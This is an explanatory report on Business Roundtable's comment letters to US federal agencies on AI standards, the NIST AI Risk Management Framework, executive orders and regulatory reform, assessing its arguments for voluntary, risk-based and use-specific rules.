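# Business Roundtable's comments to US agencies on AI rules and executive orders

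## Who Business Roundtable is and what it has filed

Business Roundtable is an association of the chief executives of large US companies. It lobbies Congress, the White House and federal agencies on matters that concern big business in general, from construction permits to data privacy. Since 2019 it has sent federal agencies at least eleven formal letters on artificial intelligence (AI). Most respond to official requests for comment on technical standards, regulation, President Biden's 2023 AI executive order and the AI Action Plan that the Trump administration published in July 2025.

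Each of these letters is a filing, a document the association formally submitted to an agency. The Roundtable also issues press statements, which are shorter and commit it to less. On 7 July 2023, it answered questions about national AI priorities in a letter to the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP) (Business Roundtable, 2023) and issued a press release with a few sentences on the same subject from Joshua Bolten, its chief executive (Business Roundtable, 2023).

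Business Roundtable says in its OSTP letter that its members are more than 200 chief executives, whose companies "support" one in four American jobs and almost a quarter of US GDP. These are the association's own figures, and a company can support more jobs than it has employees. In a February 2024 letter, Business Roundtable (2024) listed technology, communications, retail, finance, health, defense, manufacturing, hospitality and insurance among its members' industries, and claimed to represent "every sector" of the economy. In its March 2025 letter on the AI Action Plan, it changed this to "nearly every sector".

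In June 2019 Business Roundtable (2019) described its members as "developers and users of AI", and by 2024 its letters called them "among the world's largest developers and deployers". A developer builds an AI system, and a deployer puts it to use, as a bank does when it uses one to look for fraud. Many trade associations speak for a single industry, such as software or banking, so the Roundtable is unusual in having both sellers and buyers of AI among its members. Their interests can conflict. If a hiring tool turns out to discriminate, its maker and the employer using it would each prefer that the law hold the other responsible. The Roundtable therefore has good reason to ask for things that both groups can accept, which is important context for reading its letters. The "users" it refers to are companies, and the job applicants screened by such a tool are not members.

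### The Responsible AI Initiative

Business Roundtable (2022) set out its views on AI most fully in its Responsible AI Initiative, launched on 26 January 2022, when the association had over 230 chief executives as members. The initiative consists of two documents, one for companies and one for government.

The *Roadmap for Responsible Artificial Intelligence*, the document for companies, sets out principles that call on them to build AI with diverse teams, reduce unfair bias, make systems transparent and explainable, and train their workforce. Companies should also adapt their existing governance to AI and apply it throughout the organisation. *Why the Business Roundtable just released new guidelines for 'responsible' A.I* (Meyer and Murray, 2022) lists some principles that the launch announcement left out: constant evaluation of systems, responsible collection and use of data, a company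 culture that supports these practices, and security from the start.

The second document, Business Roundtable's *Policy Recommendations for Responsible Artificial Intelligence* (2022), makes ten recommendations to the administration, Congress and regulators. They include rules that are "contextual, proportional and use-case specific", the use of existing legal frameworks where possible, work on global standards, and spending on AI education. The recommendations rest on the premise that people and firms will adopt AI only if they trust it, and that industry and government share responsibility for that trust. The document also went into the record of a House hearing.

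*CEOs of America's biggest companies detail how to achieve 'responsible A.I.'* (Kahn, 2022) describes the Roundtable as "an influential lobbying group" that was "wading into" a thorny topic. Meyer and Murray noted that the association had long advised the government on regulation, but that advising its own members on how to use AI was new. Julie Sweet, the chief executive of Accenture, led the work. She told Murray that it took six months and drew on nearly all the member companies, and when he asked whether any had objected, she answered, "Not to my knowledge." Agreeing committed the companies to little, since the launch announcement offers the principles "for businesses to consider" and, as Meyer and Murray observed, the Roundtable has no tools to enforce them. The initiative is therefore much better evidence of what the chief executives were willing to endorse in public than of what their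 companies do.

Business Roundtable's later filings drew on its earlier AI documents. Its June 2023 letter on AI accountability focused on the objectives of "Responsible AI" (Business Roundtable, 2023), and a letter on global standards a year later cited its 2022 recommendations. Business Roundtable also enclosed the documents containing these objectives and recommendations with a July 2023 letter to two senators (Business Roundtable, 2023), but that letter is not an agency filing because it went to Congress.

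### How a comment works

The effect a letter to an agency can have depends on the type of proceeding. An agency that wants to bind companies normally goes through rulemaking. It publishes a proposed rule, takes written comments from anyone, and then issues a final rule. It must respond to significant comments when it issues the final rule, and a court may strike the rule down if the agency ignores a serious objection.

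In 2024 the Justice Department set out to restrict the transfer of Americans' sensitive personal data to "countries of concern". Business Roundtable commented on the department's advance notice, an early stage at which an agency tests ideas, and again on the proposed rule that followed in October. The department had to respond in writing to any significant point in the second letter.

A request for information (RFI) creates no such duty. It is an agency's public call for views, made before the agency has decided anything, and it binds neither side. In late 2025, for instance, OSTP asked universities, companies, state governments and others how to speed up American science, and promised only that the answers would "inform" the executive branch's efforts. It received more than 12,000 comments (McKenzie, 2026, *Science Community Weighs in on Federal Plans to Accelerate US Innovation*) and did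 not have to reply to any of them. Agencies may also publish responses to comments on draft voluntary guidance, or on a memorandum that instructs other agencies, but the law does not require them to.

All eleven known filings on AI belong to this looser kind. Nine answer an RFI or a similar call for views, and two comment on drafts. The likeliest reason is the choice of addressee. Most of the letters went to four agencies:

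- The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), part of the Commerce Department, writes technical standards and guidance, including the voluntary AI Risk Management Framework (AI RMF) of January 2023.
- The National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), also in Commerce, advises on communications and internet policy.
- The Office of Management and Budget (OMB), in the White House, instructs federal agencies.
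- OSTP, also in the White House, advises the president on science and technology.

None of the four regulates how private companies use AI.

Responding to an RFI is still worthwhile because the agency has not yet written a first draft, so suggestions are easiest to adopt. Unlike a rulemaking, though, an RFI often produces no public explanation of why the agency accepted or rejected an argument. The only record may be the letter and, some months later, a policy that may resemble it.

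### Executive Order 14110 and the statement of October 2023

Several of the filings concern Executive Order 14110, *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (White House, 2023), which President Biden signed on 30 October 2023. The order sets out eight principles, covering safety and security, innovation and competition, workers, civil rights, consumers, privacy, the government's own use of AI, and international leadership. It also singles out "dual-use foundation models", very large general-purpose models that could, for example, help non-experts make biological weapons or carry out powerful cyberattacks.

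Executive orders direct the government and leave most of the detail to agencies, so this one led to many guidance documents, reports and requests for comment. The Roundtable wrote its February 2024 letter in response to NIST's part of that work. President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025. Three days later he signed Executive Order 14179, *Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence*, which the U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2025) cited in its own letter on the AI Action Plan.

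On the day Biden signed his order, Business Roundtable (2023) published a three-sentence statement by Bolten. He praised the promise of AI and the members' commitment to developing it responsibly, wrote "We appreciate the Biden Administration's focus on this important issue", and urged policymakers to work closely with business. The next day the White House (2023) reprinted the statement in full, in a collection of reactions from politicians, companies and civil society groups that it said had "applauded" the order.

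The statements in the collection varied in how strongly they supported the order. Aaron Levie, the head of the software company Box, called it "the gold standard", whereas Kent Walker of Alphabet, Google's parent company, said Alphabet was still reviewing it. Bolten's statement is closer to Walker's. He thanked the administration for paying attention and took no position on any provision. The White House quoted him accurately but counted him as a supporter, which his statement does not fully support. The statement was also not a filing, because no agency had asked for it and it recommended no particular measure.

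### The known filings

The series began with the 2019 letter to NIST. In March 2020 Business Roundtable commented on OMB's draft instructions to agencies about regulating AI. It began filing more often in 2023, after ChatGPT had made AI a political subject, and continued to do so after the presidency changed hands. It sent four of the letters in 2025. After the one on the AI Action Plan, it wrote about federal AI research in May, and in October it sent OSTP a long letter on which regulations to revise or remove.

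The fourth is easy to miss because its title does not mention AI. It is Business Roundtable's reply to OSTP's call for ideas on American science. In it, Business Roundtable asks for federal law to displace state AI laws, and supports both a national pool of computing power for researchers and the Genesis Mission, a federal programme that brings private AI technology into government laboratories. The reply is undated, but it cites the October letter, and Dille's *OSTP Wants Policy Proposals to Bolster S&T Ecosystem* gives 26 December 2025 as the deadline for responses.

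| Date | Recipient | Subject | Kind of call |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 June 2019 | NIST | Plan for federal work on AI standards | RFI |
| 13 March 2020 | OMB | Guidance to agencies on regulating AI | Draft memorandum |
| Probably January 2022 | NIST | Concept paper for the AI RMF | RFI |
| 12 June 2023 | NTIA | AI accountability policy | Request for comment |
| 7 July 2023 | OSTP | National priorities for AI | RFI |
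| 2 February 2024 | NIST | NIST's tasks under Executive Order 14110 | RFI |
| 31 May 2024 | NIST | Plan for global engagement on AI standards | Draft plan |
| March 2025 | Federal coordination office for computing research (NITRD) | AI Action Plan | RFI |
| May 2025 | NITRD | National AI research and development plan | RFI |
| October 2025 | OSTP | Regulatory reform on AI | RFI |
| Probably December 2025 | OSTP | Accelerating American science | RFI |

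The letter on the AI RMF concept paper is known only from the Roundtable's mention of it in February 2024. A search for its text found nothing, and its date is an estimate. The software industry's association, BSA (2022), commented on the same paper on 25 January 2022, one day before the Roundtable launched its initiative. NIST later published two full drafts of the framework. The Roundtable does not appear in NIST's *Comments on the 1st Draft of AI Risk Management Framework* (2022) or its *Comments on the 2nd Draft of AI Risk Management Framework*. Two large members did comment in their own names. Accenture commented on both drafts, and Visa, whose chief executive then chaired the Roundtable's technology committee, commented on the second.

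Other gaps are harder to interpret. In November 2023, OMB's *Request for Comments on Advancing Governance, Innovation, and Risk Management* (2023) invited views on a draft memorandum that would make agencies adopt minimum safeguards wherever their use of AI affected people's rights or safety. A search found no Roundtable comment on the draft, which OMB finalised in 2024 and later rescinded and replaced under President Trump. Less targeted searches also found none on OMB's 2024 RFI about buying AI, NTIA's request about open-weight models (which anyone can download and run), or two rules the Commerce Department proposed in 2024. One would have made cloud companies verify their foreign customers, and the other would have made developers of the most powerful models report to the government. The searches may have missed comments on any of these.

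Commerce published the "AI diffusion" export rule in January 2025 as an interim final rule, meaning that it did not first propose the rule for comment. The National Foreign Trade Council and five other associations objected to this in a letter to President Biden (NFTC, *Export Controls Rulemaking*, 2025). The Roundtable did not sign the letter, and a search found no comment of its own on the rule. On 13 May 2025, Commerce announced that it was withdrawing the rule, which was due to take effect two days later (Snyder, *BIS Rescinds Biden Administration's AI Diffusion Export Control Rule*, 2025).

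The gaps on the two Commerce proposals and the export rule matter most, because those three would have bound companies. If the Roundtable did not comment on any of the three, it has never given its views on AI in a proceeding where an agency had to respond to them.

No agency filing from 2026 turned up either, although other business groups were active. In February, ten associations, not including the Roundtable, wrote to the Commerce Secretary to defend the AI RMF, according to BSA's *Industry Groups* (2026). In March, NIST received over 80 substantive comments on the security of AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks on their own. *Securing AI Agent Systems* (Wallsten and Oh Lam, 2026) includes letters from a dozen or so trade associations but none from the Roundtable. It covers only a selection of the comments, so the Roundtable may still have filed one. An undated press statement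 did turn up, in which Business Roundtable welcomed a Trump executive order on AI and the cybersecurity of critical infrastructure. As in October 2023, Bolten thanked the administration and asked it to keep working with business.

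## Voluntary standards and the letters to NIST

Business Roundtable has sent more of its AI letters to NIST than to any other agency, mainly about voluntary standards. A technical standard is a published, agreed way of doing or measuring something, such as testing how often a face-recognition system makes mistakes. It is voluntary if no law requires anyone to follow it. Voluntary standards fall between regulations and company policies. A regulation comes from an agency with legal powers, and a company that breaks one can face a fine or a court order. A company's own policy binds its staff, but the company writes it alone and can drop it at any time. A company is also free to ignore a voluntary standard, though it can't change the standard on its own.

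A voluntary standard can still become binding in practice, for example when a customer writes it into a contract. In its June 2019 letter to NIST, Business Roundtable (2019) asked the government to use international standards, where appropriate, when it buys AI. Companies selling to the government would then have to meet them. Regulators can also adopt voluntary guidance. CTA (2024), the consumer technology industry's association, warned NIST that regulators in different sectors might apply the same general guideline differently.

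### The AI Risk Management Framework

The AI Risk Management Framework (AI RMF) is the most important voluntary document in the Roundtable's letters. It is government guidance, whereas most technical standards come from bodies such as the International Organization for Standardization. Congress called for it in a 2020 law. According to NIST's *AI RMF Development* (2021), the agency issued a request for information in July 2021 and a concept paper that December. It published two full drafts in 2022 and, after three workshops in all, released version 1.0 on 26 January 2023.

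NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)* (2023) divides the work of handling risk into four functions. An employer that uses software to rank job applicants might apply them like this:

- **Govern:** The employer decides who may approve such software and who answers for its mistakes. This function applies to everything the organisation does with AI.
- **Map:** It works out what the software is for, where its data comes from and whom it could harm.
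- **Measure:** It tests the software, for instance by comparing the rankings of equally qualified men and women.
- **Manage:** It decides which problems matter most, then fixes, restricts or abandons the software and keeps checking it.

NIST does not inspect or penalise anyone under the AI RMF. The framework also does not set a risk tolerance, the amount of risk an organisation will accept to reach its goals. Where no law or industry guideline sets a limit, NIST tells organisations to define a reasonable one themselves. Two employers could therefore run the same test, find the same gap between men and women, make opposite decisions and both claim to have followed the framework.

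### From premature standards to a single framework

In its 2019 letter, the Roundtable warned the government against "premature standards setting for still nascent applications" and prescriptive frameworks that could hold back the use of AI. It did want NIST to define the characteristics of trustworthy AI, with help from industry and researchers, and to bring people together on explainability and accountability, using its own privacy and cybersecurity frameworks as a model.

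The AI RMF closely resembles what the Roundtable had asked for, but this is weak evidence of influence, since NIST was already producing frameworks of this kind. The Roundtable's part in the drafting is hard to trace because its letter on the concept paper is missing and its earliest surviving comments on the framework date from 2023, after version 1.0 came out.

In April 2023, Senators John Hickenlooper and Marsha Blackburn wrote to the heads of six business associations, including Bolten, to ask how their members were using the AI RMF (U.S. Senate, 2023). The Roundtable briefed the senators' staff and followed up in writing on 17 July, describing the framework's values as "voluntary, risk-based and rights-preserving" and closely aligned with its own *Roadmap*. It added that other federal frameworks and guidance should be consistent with the AI RMF to avoid "uncertainty and fragmentation".

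Business Roundtable had made the same request ten days earlier in its letter to OSTP. OSTP had asked how to make the best use of both the AI RMF and the *Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights*, its own 2022 list of protections people should have from automated systems. Business Roundtable (2023) did not mention the *Blueprint* in its answer, but it praised the AI RMF. It also suggested improvements, including new profiles for large language models and more detail on how to put the framework's social and technical parts into practice.

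By 2023, the Roundtable was more worried about agencies issuing conflicting guidance than about standards arriving too early. Consistent guidance would save companies from doing the same work several times. It could also restrain other agencies. If an agency wanted to recommend a firm limit on errors, it might be told that the AI RMF leaves such limits to each organisation.

### The response to Executive Order 14110

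President Biden's order of October 2023 gave NIST a great deal of new work. In an RFI published on 21 December, NIST (2023) asked for help with several tasks:

- a companion to the AI RMF for generative AI, which produces text, images and other content;
- guidance and benchmarks for evaluating what AI systems can do, with a focus on abilities that could cause harm;
- guidelines for red-teaming, in which testers attack a system to find its flaws, especially for dual-use foundation models;
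- a report on ways to label and detect AI-generated content;
- a plan for working with other countries on AI standards.

The deadline was 2 February 2024, which gave respondents six weeks, including the holidays. On 9 January the Roundtable and eleven other associations asked for at least 60 more days. Their letter, the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Coalition Multi Trade NIST Extension Request* (2024), cites the complexity of the questions and the holiday timing. Axios noted that delaying the order's timetable could set back American action on AI. The extension would have run into early April, and NIST released its drafts on 29 April, so the agency would have had less than four weeks to use the answers. NIST seems to have kept to its deadline. It received more than 200 responses, almost all of them by 3 February, and the Roundtable's arrived on 2 February.

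In the introduction to that response, the part of the letter that appears on its web page, Business Roundtable asked for broadly applicable guidelines that companies could adapt to particular uses and types of AI. It wanted NIST to set clear goals for American leadership and explain how the new work related to what already existed. It also encouraged the agency to gather more comments and take the time the work merited. It took no position there on red-teaming or the labelling of AI-generated content. Its general requests resembled those of the technology companies whose comments Axios summarised. Those companies wanted guidance that was not too prescriptive and fitted with other countries' rules.

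NIST (2024) then invited comments on four drafts, covering generative AI, secure software development, AI-generated content and global standards. The Roundtable's letter of 31 May addresses the global standards draft and is the group's fullest defence of the voluntary approach. The Roundtable wrote that industry should continue to lead the development of standards, with support from government, universities and civil society. It asked NIST to stress the contrast with the slower "top-down" methods of other countries. It called the timely creation of standards "essential", though it had asked NIST for more time four months earlier, and warned standards bodies not to "get ahead of the science". It also argued that the riskiest uses of AI should have stricter standards and that new US guidance should match the AI RMF.

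The letter also praised the US AI Safety Institute Consortium, a partnership of companies, researchers and others that worked with NIST's US AI Safety Institute. ThePrint reported that the Commerce Department set up the consortium to lay the foundations for a "new measurement science in AI safety".

The Roundtable continued to support the institute under President Trump. In a letter on the federal AI research plan dated 28 May 2025, Business Roundtable (2025) urged the administration to support and maintain the institute, arguing that its tests and guidelines would "help accelerate trustworthy AI innovation". The letter presented standards as a continuation of Trump's 2019 executive order on AI and recommended that they be "voluntary, harmonized, flexible and industry-driven". Six days later, the Commerce Department renamed the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, dropping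 "safety" from its name.

### Does the argument for voluntary standards hold?

The Roundtable argues for voluntary standards on the grounds that AI changes faster than rules can, companies know its risks best, and companies will use guidance they helped to write.

Business Roundtable (2023) told NTIA that AI tools change so fast, and have so many uses, that some features of responsible AI may not suit technical standards at all. Rules about particular technologies do go out of date, but so does voluntary guidance. NIST released the AI RMF two months after ChatGPT appeared and did not finish the companion for generative AI until July 2024. In a 2026 keynote, Schlenoff noted that there were still no consensus standards for AI agents, although agents had come into use in 2024 and 2025. NIST has the advantage of being able to revise its guidance without a rulemaking, but version 1.0 of the AI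 RMF is almost four years old. The pace of change in AI is a good reason not to write technical details into law, but a much weaker reason to avoid rules about results, since a ban on discriminatory hiring applies whatever software the employer uses.

Companies can see their own data, test results and customer complaints, which regulators often cannot. However, NIST explains in the AI RMF that this knowledge is scattered. A developer may not disclose how it measured risk, and a deployer may not realise that its use of the system creates risks the developer never considered. The people harmed may not use the system at all. The Roundtable's members include developers and deployers, but not these people. A company that knows about a risk may also have little reason to reduce it, especially when the harm falls on somebody else.

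The Roundtable has acknowledged limits to what companies know. In its July 2023 letter to OSTP, it wrote that experts were still working to understand some of AI's national security risks, and that more government guidance could help with proxy bias, which arises when a system discriminates through a stand-in for race or sex, such as a postcode.

The claim that companies use guidance they helped to write is plausible, because people who must apply a document can point out what is unworkable. Business Roundtable's letters include examples but no measurements. It told OSTP that members were "at the forefront" of putting the AI RMF into practice, and described an engineering method from the consulting firm Booz Allen that builds transparency and tracking into AI systems, and IBM's company-wide "Ethics by Design" framework. To show members following its own *Roadmap*, it cited a platform from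 the software company SAS with tools for detecting bias and monitoring performance. None of the three examples shows that the AI RMF changed what a company did, and the SAS and Booz Allen examples are partly advertisements, since both companies sell these services to clients.

The Roundtable also sent the senators case studies of ten members. It had released them in January 2023, the same month NIST released the AI RMF, so they can show little about the finished framework's effects. Better evidence would be a count of the members that use the framework, or a comparison of their AI failures with those of companies that do not.

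Even if most companies adopt a voluntary standard, careless ones may ignore it, and they are more likely to cause harm. They may also save money by skipping tests, which puts pressure on their competitors to do the same. The Roundtable partly addresses this problem by noting that consumer protection law already applies to AI, suggesting that the government reward good-faith efforts and encourage self-assessment, and accepting that some binding rules may be necessary. But a company can turn down a reward, and existing law is often enforced only after someone has been hurt.

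A company can also adopt a framework without taking it seriously. Writing for the Centre for the Governance of AI, a nonprofit research organisation in Oxford, Schuett and Anderljung (2022) warned in *Comments on the Initial Draft of the NIST AI Risk Management Framework* that some organisations might apply the framework "in a box-ticking fashion". They recommended that internal auditors check whether it was working.

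Schuett and Anderljung mainly criticized the draft for giving too little weight to catastrophic risks, which may be unlikely but would do immense damage. NIST's concept paper had included a passage on these risks and on the need for "alignment of ever more powerful advanced AI systems", but the agency left it out of the first draft, and they asked for it to be restored. They also wanted more attention to deliberate misuse, such as using a drug-discovery system to identify new toxins.

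In the final version, NIST acknowledges that AI risks can be improbable and severe, and says that work on a system that presents catastrophic risks should stop until the organisation can manage them. It leaves that judgement to the organisation. This is a weak safeguard because outsiders would suffer most of the damage from a catastrophe, and a company deciding for itself may accept more risk than they would.

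The Roundtable has not answered this criticism directly in any public letter. It might have done so in the missing letter on the concept paper, which contained the passage. In July 2023 the Roundtable recognised that malicious actors could use AI for sophisticated cyberattacks, and recommended training, privacy technology and international cooperation. It came closest to a position on catastrophic risk in March 2025, when it asked the government to focus on real-world threats rather than speculative harm.

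### The framework since 2024

NIST published the generative AI companion, the secure software guidance and the global standards plan in July 2024, and the report on AI-generated content that November. It also drafted guidelines on the misuse of dual-use foundation models, a subject much closer to what Schuett and Anderljung had asked for. Business groups were wary of these guidelines. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2024) asked NIST to clarify their role and reminded it that the executive order had called for guidance to promote "consensus industry standards".

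Trump's revocation of the order in January 2025 did not cancel the AI RMF, which predated the order and had come from an act of Congress. In July 2025, however, the AI Action Plan directed NIST to remove the framework's references to misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion. Removing the diversity references affects something the Roundtable had praised in its letter to the senators, which named design teams with a diversity of "lived experience" as a point of agreement between the AI RMF and the Roundtable's own principles.

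The instruction also shows a drawback of flexible guidance. The White House can have NIST rewrite the AI RMF without a rulemaking, even if companies have built their procedures around it.

The revision has nonetheless been slow. An August 2026 copy of NIST's website still offered version 1.0, with a notice that a revision was in progress. The agency has many other tasks because the AI Action Plan names it in more than 25 actions, according to a March briefing (NIST, 2026). Version 1.0 was still a reference point in November, when *NIST AI RMF 1.0* (Saxton, 2026) matched a set of company AI controls to the framework's 72 items.

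NIST continues to consult on new voluntary guidance. On 9 November 2026, it released a draft report on attacks against AI systems, which it now calls "Super Intelligence (SI)" systems, and invited comments until 18 December (NIST, 2026).

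## Regulating uses and demonstrated risks

Business Roundtable accepts that some binding rules on AI may be necessary. It asks that these rules apply to particular uses of AI and that their strictness depend on risk. Its letters usually make these two separate requests together, often in one sentence.

Risk-based regulation becomes stricter as harm becomes more likely or more severe. Use-specific regulation applies to what people do with an AI system, such as screening job applicants, and not to the model itself. A law requiring the same annual audit for all hiring software would be use-specific but not risk-based, because a program that schedules interviews would face the same audit as one that rejects applicants. If a law instead required security tests for any model capable of serious cyberattacks, with more tests for more capable models, it would be risk-based. It would not be use-specific,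 since it would apply before anyone had decided what to do with the model.

### From risk to demonstrable risk

In its March 2020 letter on OMB's draft instructions to agencies, Business Roundtable proposed a two-part test taken from a 1993 executive order on regulation. Under this test, an agency should regulate only if a market failure or another compelling need, such as health or safety, requires the government to step in, and if the government could not meet that need in a less intrusive way, such as through private standards or economic incentives. The test puts the burden of proof on the agency, but it does not require that anyone has already been hurt.

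The Roundtable also thought that higher-risk applications might need closer scrutiny, especially in the military, law enforcement and national security, but it opposed routinely extending the stricter standards to other uses. It wrote that self-driving cars might need a clear set of rules, but that applying exactly the same standards to virtual assistants or fraud prevention "would likely be ill-advised".

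In its June letter to NTIA, Business Roundtable (2023) asked for accountability standards tailored to "the nature and degree of risk" and to each use and context. A month later, Business Roundtable (2023) told OSTP that any American approach should be "contextual, risk-based, proportional and use-case specific". It said higher-risk applications should get deeper reviews and stricter governance, such as ethics committees. It asked the government not to over-regulate uses that had no significant impact on individuals and no "potential for societal harm", so at that point it still considered potential harm relevant to regulation.

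In its March 2025 letter on the AI Action Plan, Business Roundtable wrote that regulation should "focus on evidence-based, real-world threats rather than conjectural harm". Its earlier letters dealt mainly with how large a risk was, but this one also considered how well the risk had been established. The difference matters because a risk-based rule can normally account for a small chance of an enormous harm, while a regulator who dismissed that harm as conjectural would ignore it.

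### The eight criteria

In September 2025, OSTP (2025) asked the public which federal rules and procedures unnecessarily hinder AI. Eight criteria for judging regulations appear in Business Roundtable's *Response to Request for Information on Regulatory Reform on Artificial Intelligence*, the letter it sent in October:

- **Context-specific:** Rules should apply to defined uses or settings, not to models, systems or algorithms.
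- **Risk-based:** They should address "real-world, demonstrable risks" and target high-risk uses narrowly.
- **Adaptive:** They should define outcomes instead of detailed procedures, and agencies should be able to keep them up to date.
- **Clear:** Each company, from developer to deployer, should know what it must answer for.
- **Proportional:** Enforcement should focus on bad actors and reflect how people use AI.
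- **Universal:** The same rules should apply to companies of every size.
- **Coherent:** New rules should not duplicate those that already govern a regulated industry.
- **Consistent:** Rules should match within and between industries where appropriate.

The Roundtable concluded that the government should revise or remove any AI rules that do not meet these criteria. Read literally, this is a demanding test, because failing one criterion is enough. Some of the criteria are also in tension. For example, a ban on discriminatory outcomes adapts well to new technology but leaves an employer unsure how much testing is enough, while a fixed testing procedure is clearer but goes out of date. The Roundtable recognised part of this problem, writing that a lack of regulation and guidance can also impede innovation, and asked regulators to explain how existing rules apply to AI.

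In the letter, the Roundtable also proposes regulatory sandboxes, which it had mentioned to OSTP in 2023. In a sandbox, a company tests a product under a temporary waiver from certain rules. A bank might, for example, let an AI agent handle disputed card payments for a few thousand customers under relaxed record-keeping rules. The company would apply for the waiver, and the agency responsible for the rule would decide. Agencies would coordinate with each other and use what they learned to improve their regulations. They would also need a plan for bringing companies into full compliance, so that successful products could stay in use.

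Sandboxes can produce evidence of harm while exposing few people to it. The proposal's weak point is its test for granting a waiver. The Roundtable wants to maintain "essential protections", but it would have agencies ask whether a regulation is consistent with the AI Action Plan's goal of advancing American innovation and leadership. An agency could answer that without checking whether a waiver would leave customers worse off. Waivers also fit badly with the "universal" criterion, since a company with a waiver would follow different rules from its competitors.

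### Hiring tools, frontier models and revenue thresholds

Software that ranks job applicants fits the criteria well. It has a specific use and a familiar harm, discrimination, which an employer can check for by comparing results for different groups. Discrimination law already covers hiring decisions, and a regulator could give the developer and the employer separate duties.

Even here, the Roundtable's advice is not entirely consistent. The Roundtable asks policymakers to avoid "broad classifications of risk" for whole sectors or uses of AI in *Artificial Intelligence Policy Recommendations*, an undated summary of its views. A law that labelled all hiring software high-risk might be such a classification. To satisfy both documents, a legislature would probably have to distinguish between hiring tools according to what they decide.

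A frontier model, one of the most capable general-purpose models of its time, is much harder to fit into the criteria. Such a model might be able to break into well-defended computer networks. One customer might use it to write payroll software and another to attack a hospital, and anyone who stole it would ignore the developer's terms of use. The danger exists before anyone chooses a use, so the best time to test and secure the model is before release. A rule requiring this would apply to the model rather than to a particular use, which conflicts with the "context-specific" criterion.

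In the same letter, however, Business Roundtable urged the government to encourage "targeted transparency and accountability requirements for frontier models". It suggested evaluation disclosures, safety and security frameworks, and model cards, which are short documents that describe a model's intended use, how the developer evaluated it and how it performed.

The Roundtable could answer that its main concern is restrictions, and that disclosure does not restrict a technology. That would reconcile the two passages but leave the government with no way to stop a developer from releasing a dangerous model. The Roundtable's stated reason for disclosure is also public trust in frontier models, which are hard to understand, rather than the damage these models could do. Disclosure would probably be a modest burden on its members, since the Roundtable pointed out that many developers already publish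 such documents.

The "universal" criterion conflicts with state laws that apply only above a revenue threshold. California's SB 53, which the Roundtable cites as an example of a state AI law, requires only frontier developers with annual revenue above $500 million to publish a safety framework. The Roundtable argues that such thresholds create a "regulatory cliff" for growing companies, and that an exemption for small companies suggests a rule is too burdensome. It is right that revenue is a poor measure of danger, since a small company can also release a dangerous model, but fixed compliance costs are harder for small companies to bear. The Roundtable also has a commercial interest, because its members are large and a threshold can exempt their smaller rivals.

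### The rules it wanted changed

The October letter named several existing rules for review. Three of the requests concerned bank supervision, medical devices and a case about fake reviews.

**Bank models.** Banks use statistical models for tasks such as estimating whether a borrower will repay a loan. In 2011 the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, issued guidance on managing the risk that such models are wrong. The Roundtable asked the Federal Reserve to clarify that its version, SR 11-7, did not apply to generative AI or AI agents.

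Regulators went further than the Roundtable had asked and replaced SR 11-7 altogether with the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), issued jointly with the OCC and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation on 17 April. The new guidance excludes generative and agentic AI because they are "novel and rapidly evolving", according to the OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026), and banks will not face supervisory criticism for not following the guidance. The agencies expect it to be most relevant to banks with more than $30 billion in assets, so the revision still treats companies differently by size. The law firm Sullivan & Cromwell noted that banks' general duties to manage risk still cover the excluded tools. The Roundtable had also asked regulators to exempt AI summaries of phone calls from supervisors' requests, which the OCC's announcement does not address.

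The agencies credited only "industry feedback," so the Roundtable may have contributed to the change, but nothing links the change to its letter specifically. The exclusion also met resistance. In September, Pape (2026) reported in *AGs warn Congress that AI threatens the financial system* that state attorneys general had urged Congress to go in the opposite direction. A month later, Anand, Seers and Reggiori Wilkes (2026) reported in *Banking Watchdogs Ramp Up AI Scrutiny as Stability Fears Mount, Sources Say* that banking regulators were stepping up efforts to contain AI risks.

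On 4 November, the OCC (2026) gave its examiners a framework mainly for generative and agentic AI, using the government's new term "super intelligence". Under the framework, a bank's controls could become stricter as the potential consequences of a failure grow. For example, the OCC says a simple agent that can initiate transactions could be riskier than a sophisticated model that only helps staff with internal drafts. This is very close to the risk-based, use-specific approach the Roundtable has favoured since 2020, but examiners can consider what might go wrong as well as what already has. The framework creates no new supervisory expectations for banks, according to Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026).

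**Medical devices.** The maker of a medical device may need permission from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to change it after approval. A predetermined change control plan lets the FDA approve certain changes in advance. In the plan, the maker describes the changes and how it will assess them, as Hogan Lovells' *FDA promotes pre-approval for changes to devices, LDTs via PCCPs* explains. For example, a plan for software that reads X-rays might allow retraining on new images as long as accuracy stays above an agreed level.

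The Roundtable complained that the FDA's guidance ruled out these plans for some types of application, which it said was inconsistent with the agency's legal authority. It was probably referring to the 2024 draft guidance, which covered devices in general. The FDA had issued final guidance on plans for AI-enabled devices in August 2025, two months before the letter.

It is unclear whether the FDA has acted on the complaint. The agency planned to finalise the general guidance in fiscal 2026. The guidance is not listed in FDA's *Recent Final Medical Device Guidance Documents*, but the newest entry there dates from 3 December 2025, only two months into that fiscal year. *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* (Taylor, 2026) reports that the agency's priorities for fiscal 2027 include one final document held over from the previous year, which may be the general guidance.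 The FDA (2026) has also asked for views on how to assess and monitor devices that use generative AI.

In 2024 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) accused Rytr, an AI writing service, of giving its users the means to deceive consumers. Some subscribers had used its review-writing feature to generate tens of thousands of reviews, according to Hogan Lovells' *In rare move, FTC sets aside Rytr order for burdening AI innovation*. Rytr settled and agreed not to offer such a feature, so no court tested the allegations, though the Roundtable described the case as a ruling in which the FTC had "found" an unfair practice. The Roundtable worried that the FTC's theory could make developers liable for frauds they had not intended or known about.

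The FTC set the order aside in December 2025 by a 2–0 vote. In its *Order Reopening and Setting Aside Order*, the FTC reasoned that the feature had legitimate uses, such as producing a first draft. The original complaint had not alleged that Rytr knew of any fraud, or even that anyone had published the reviews.

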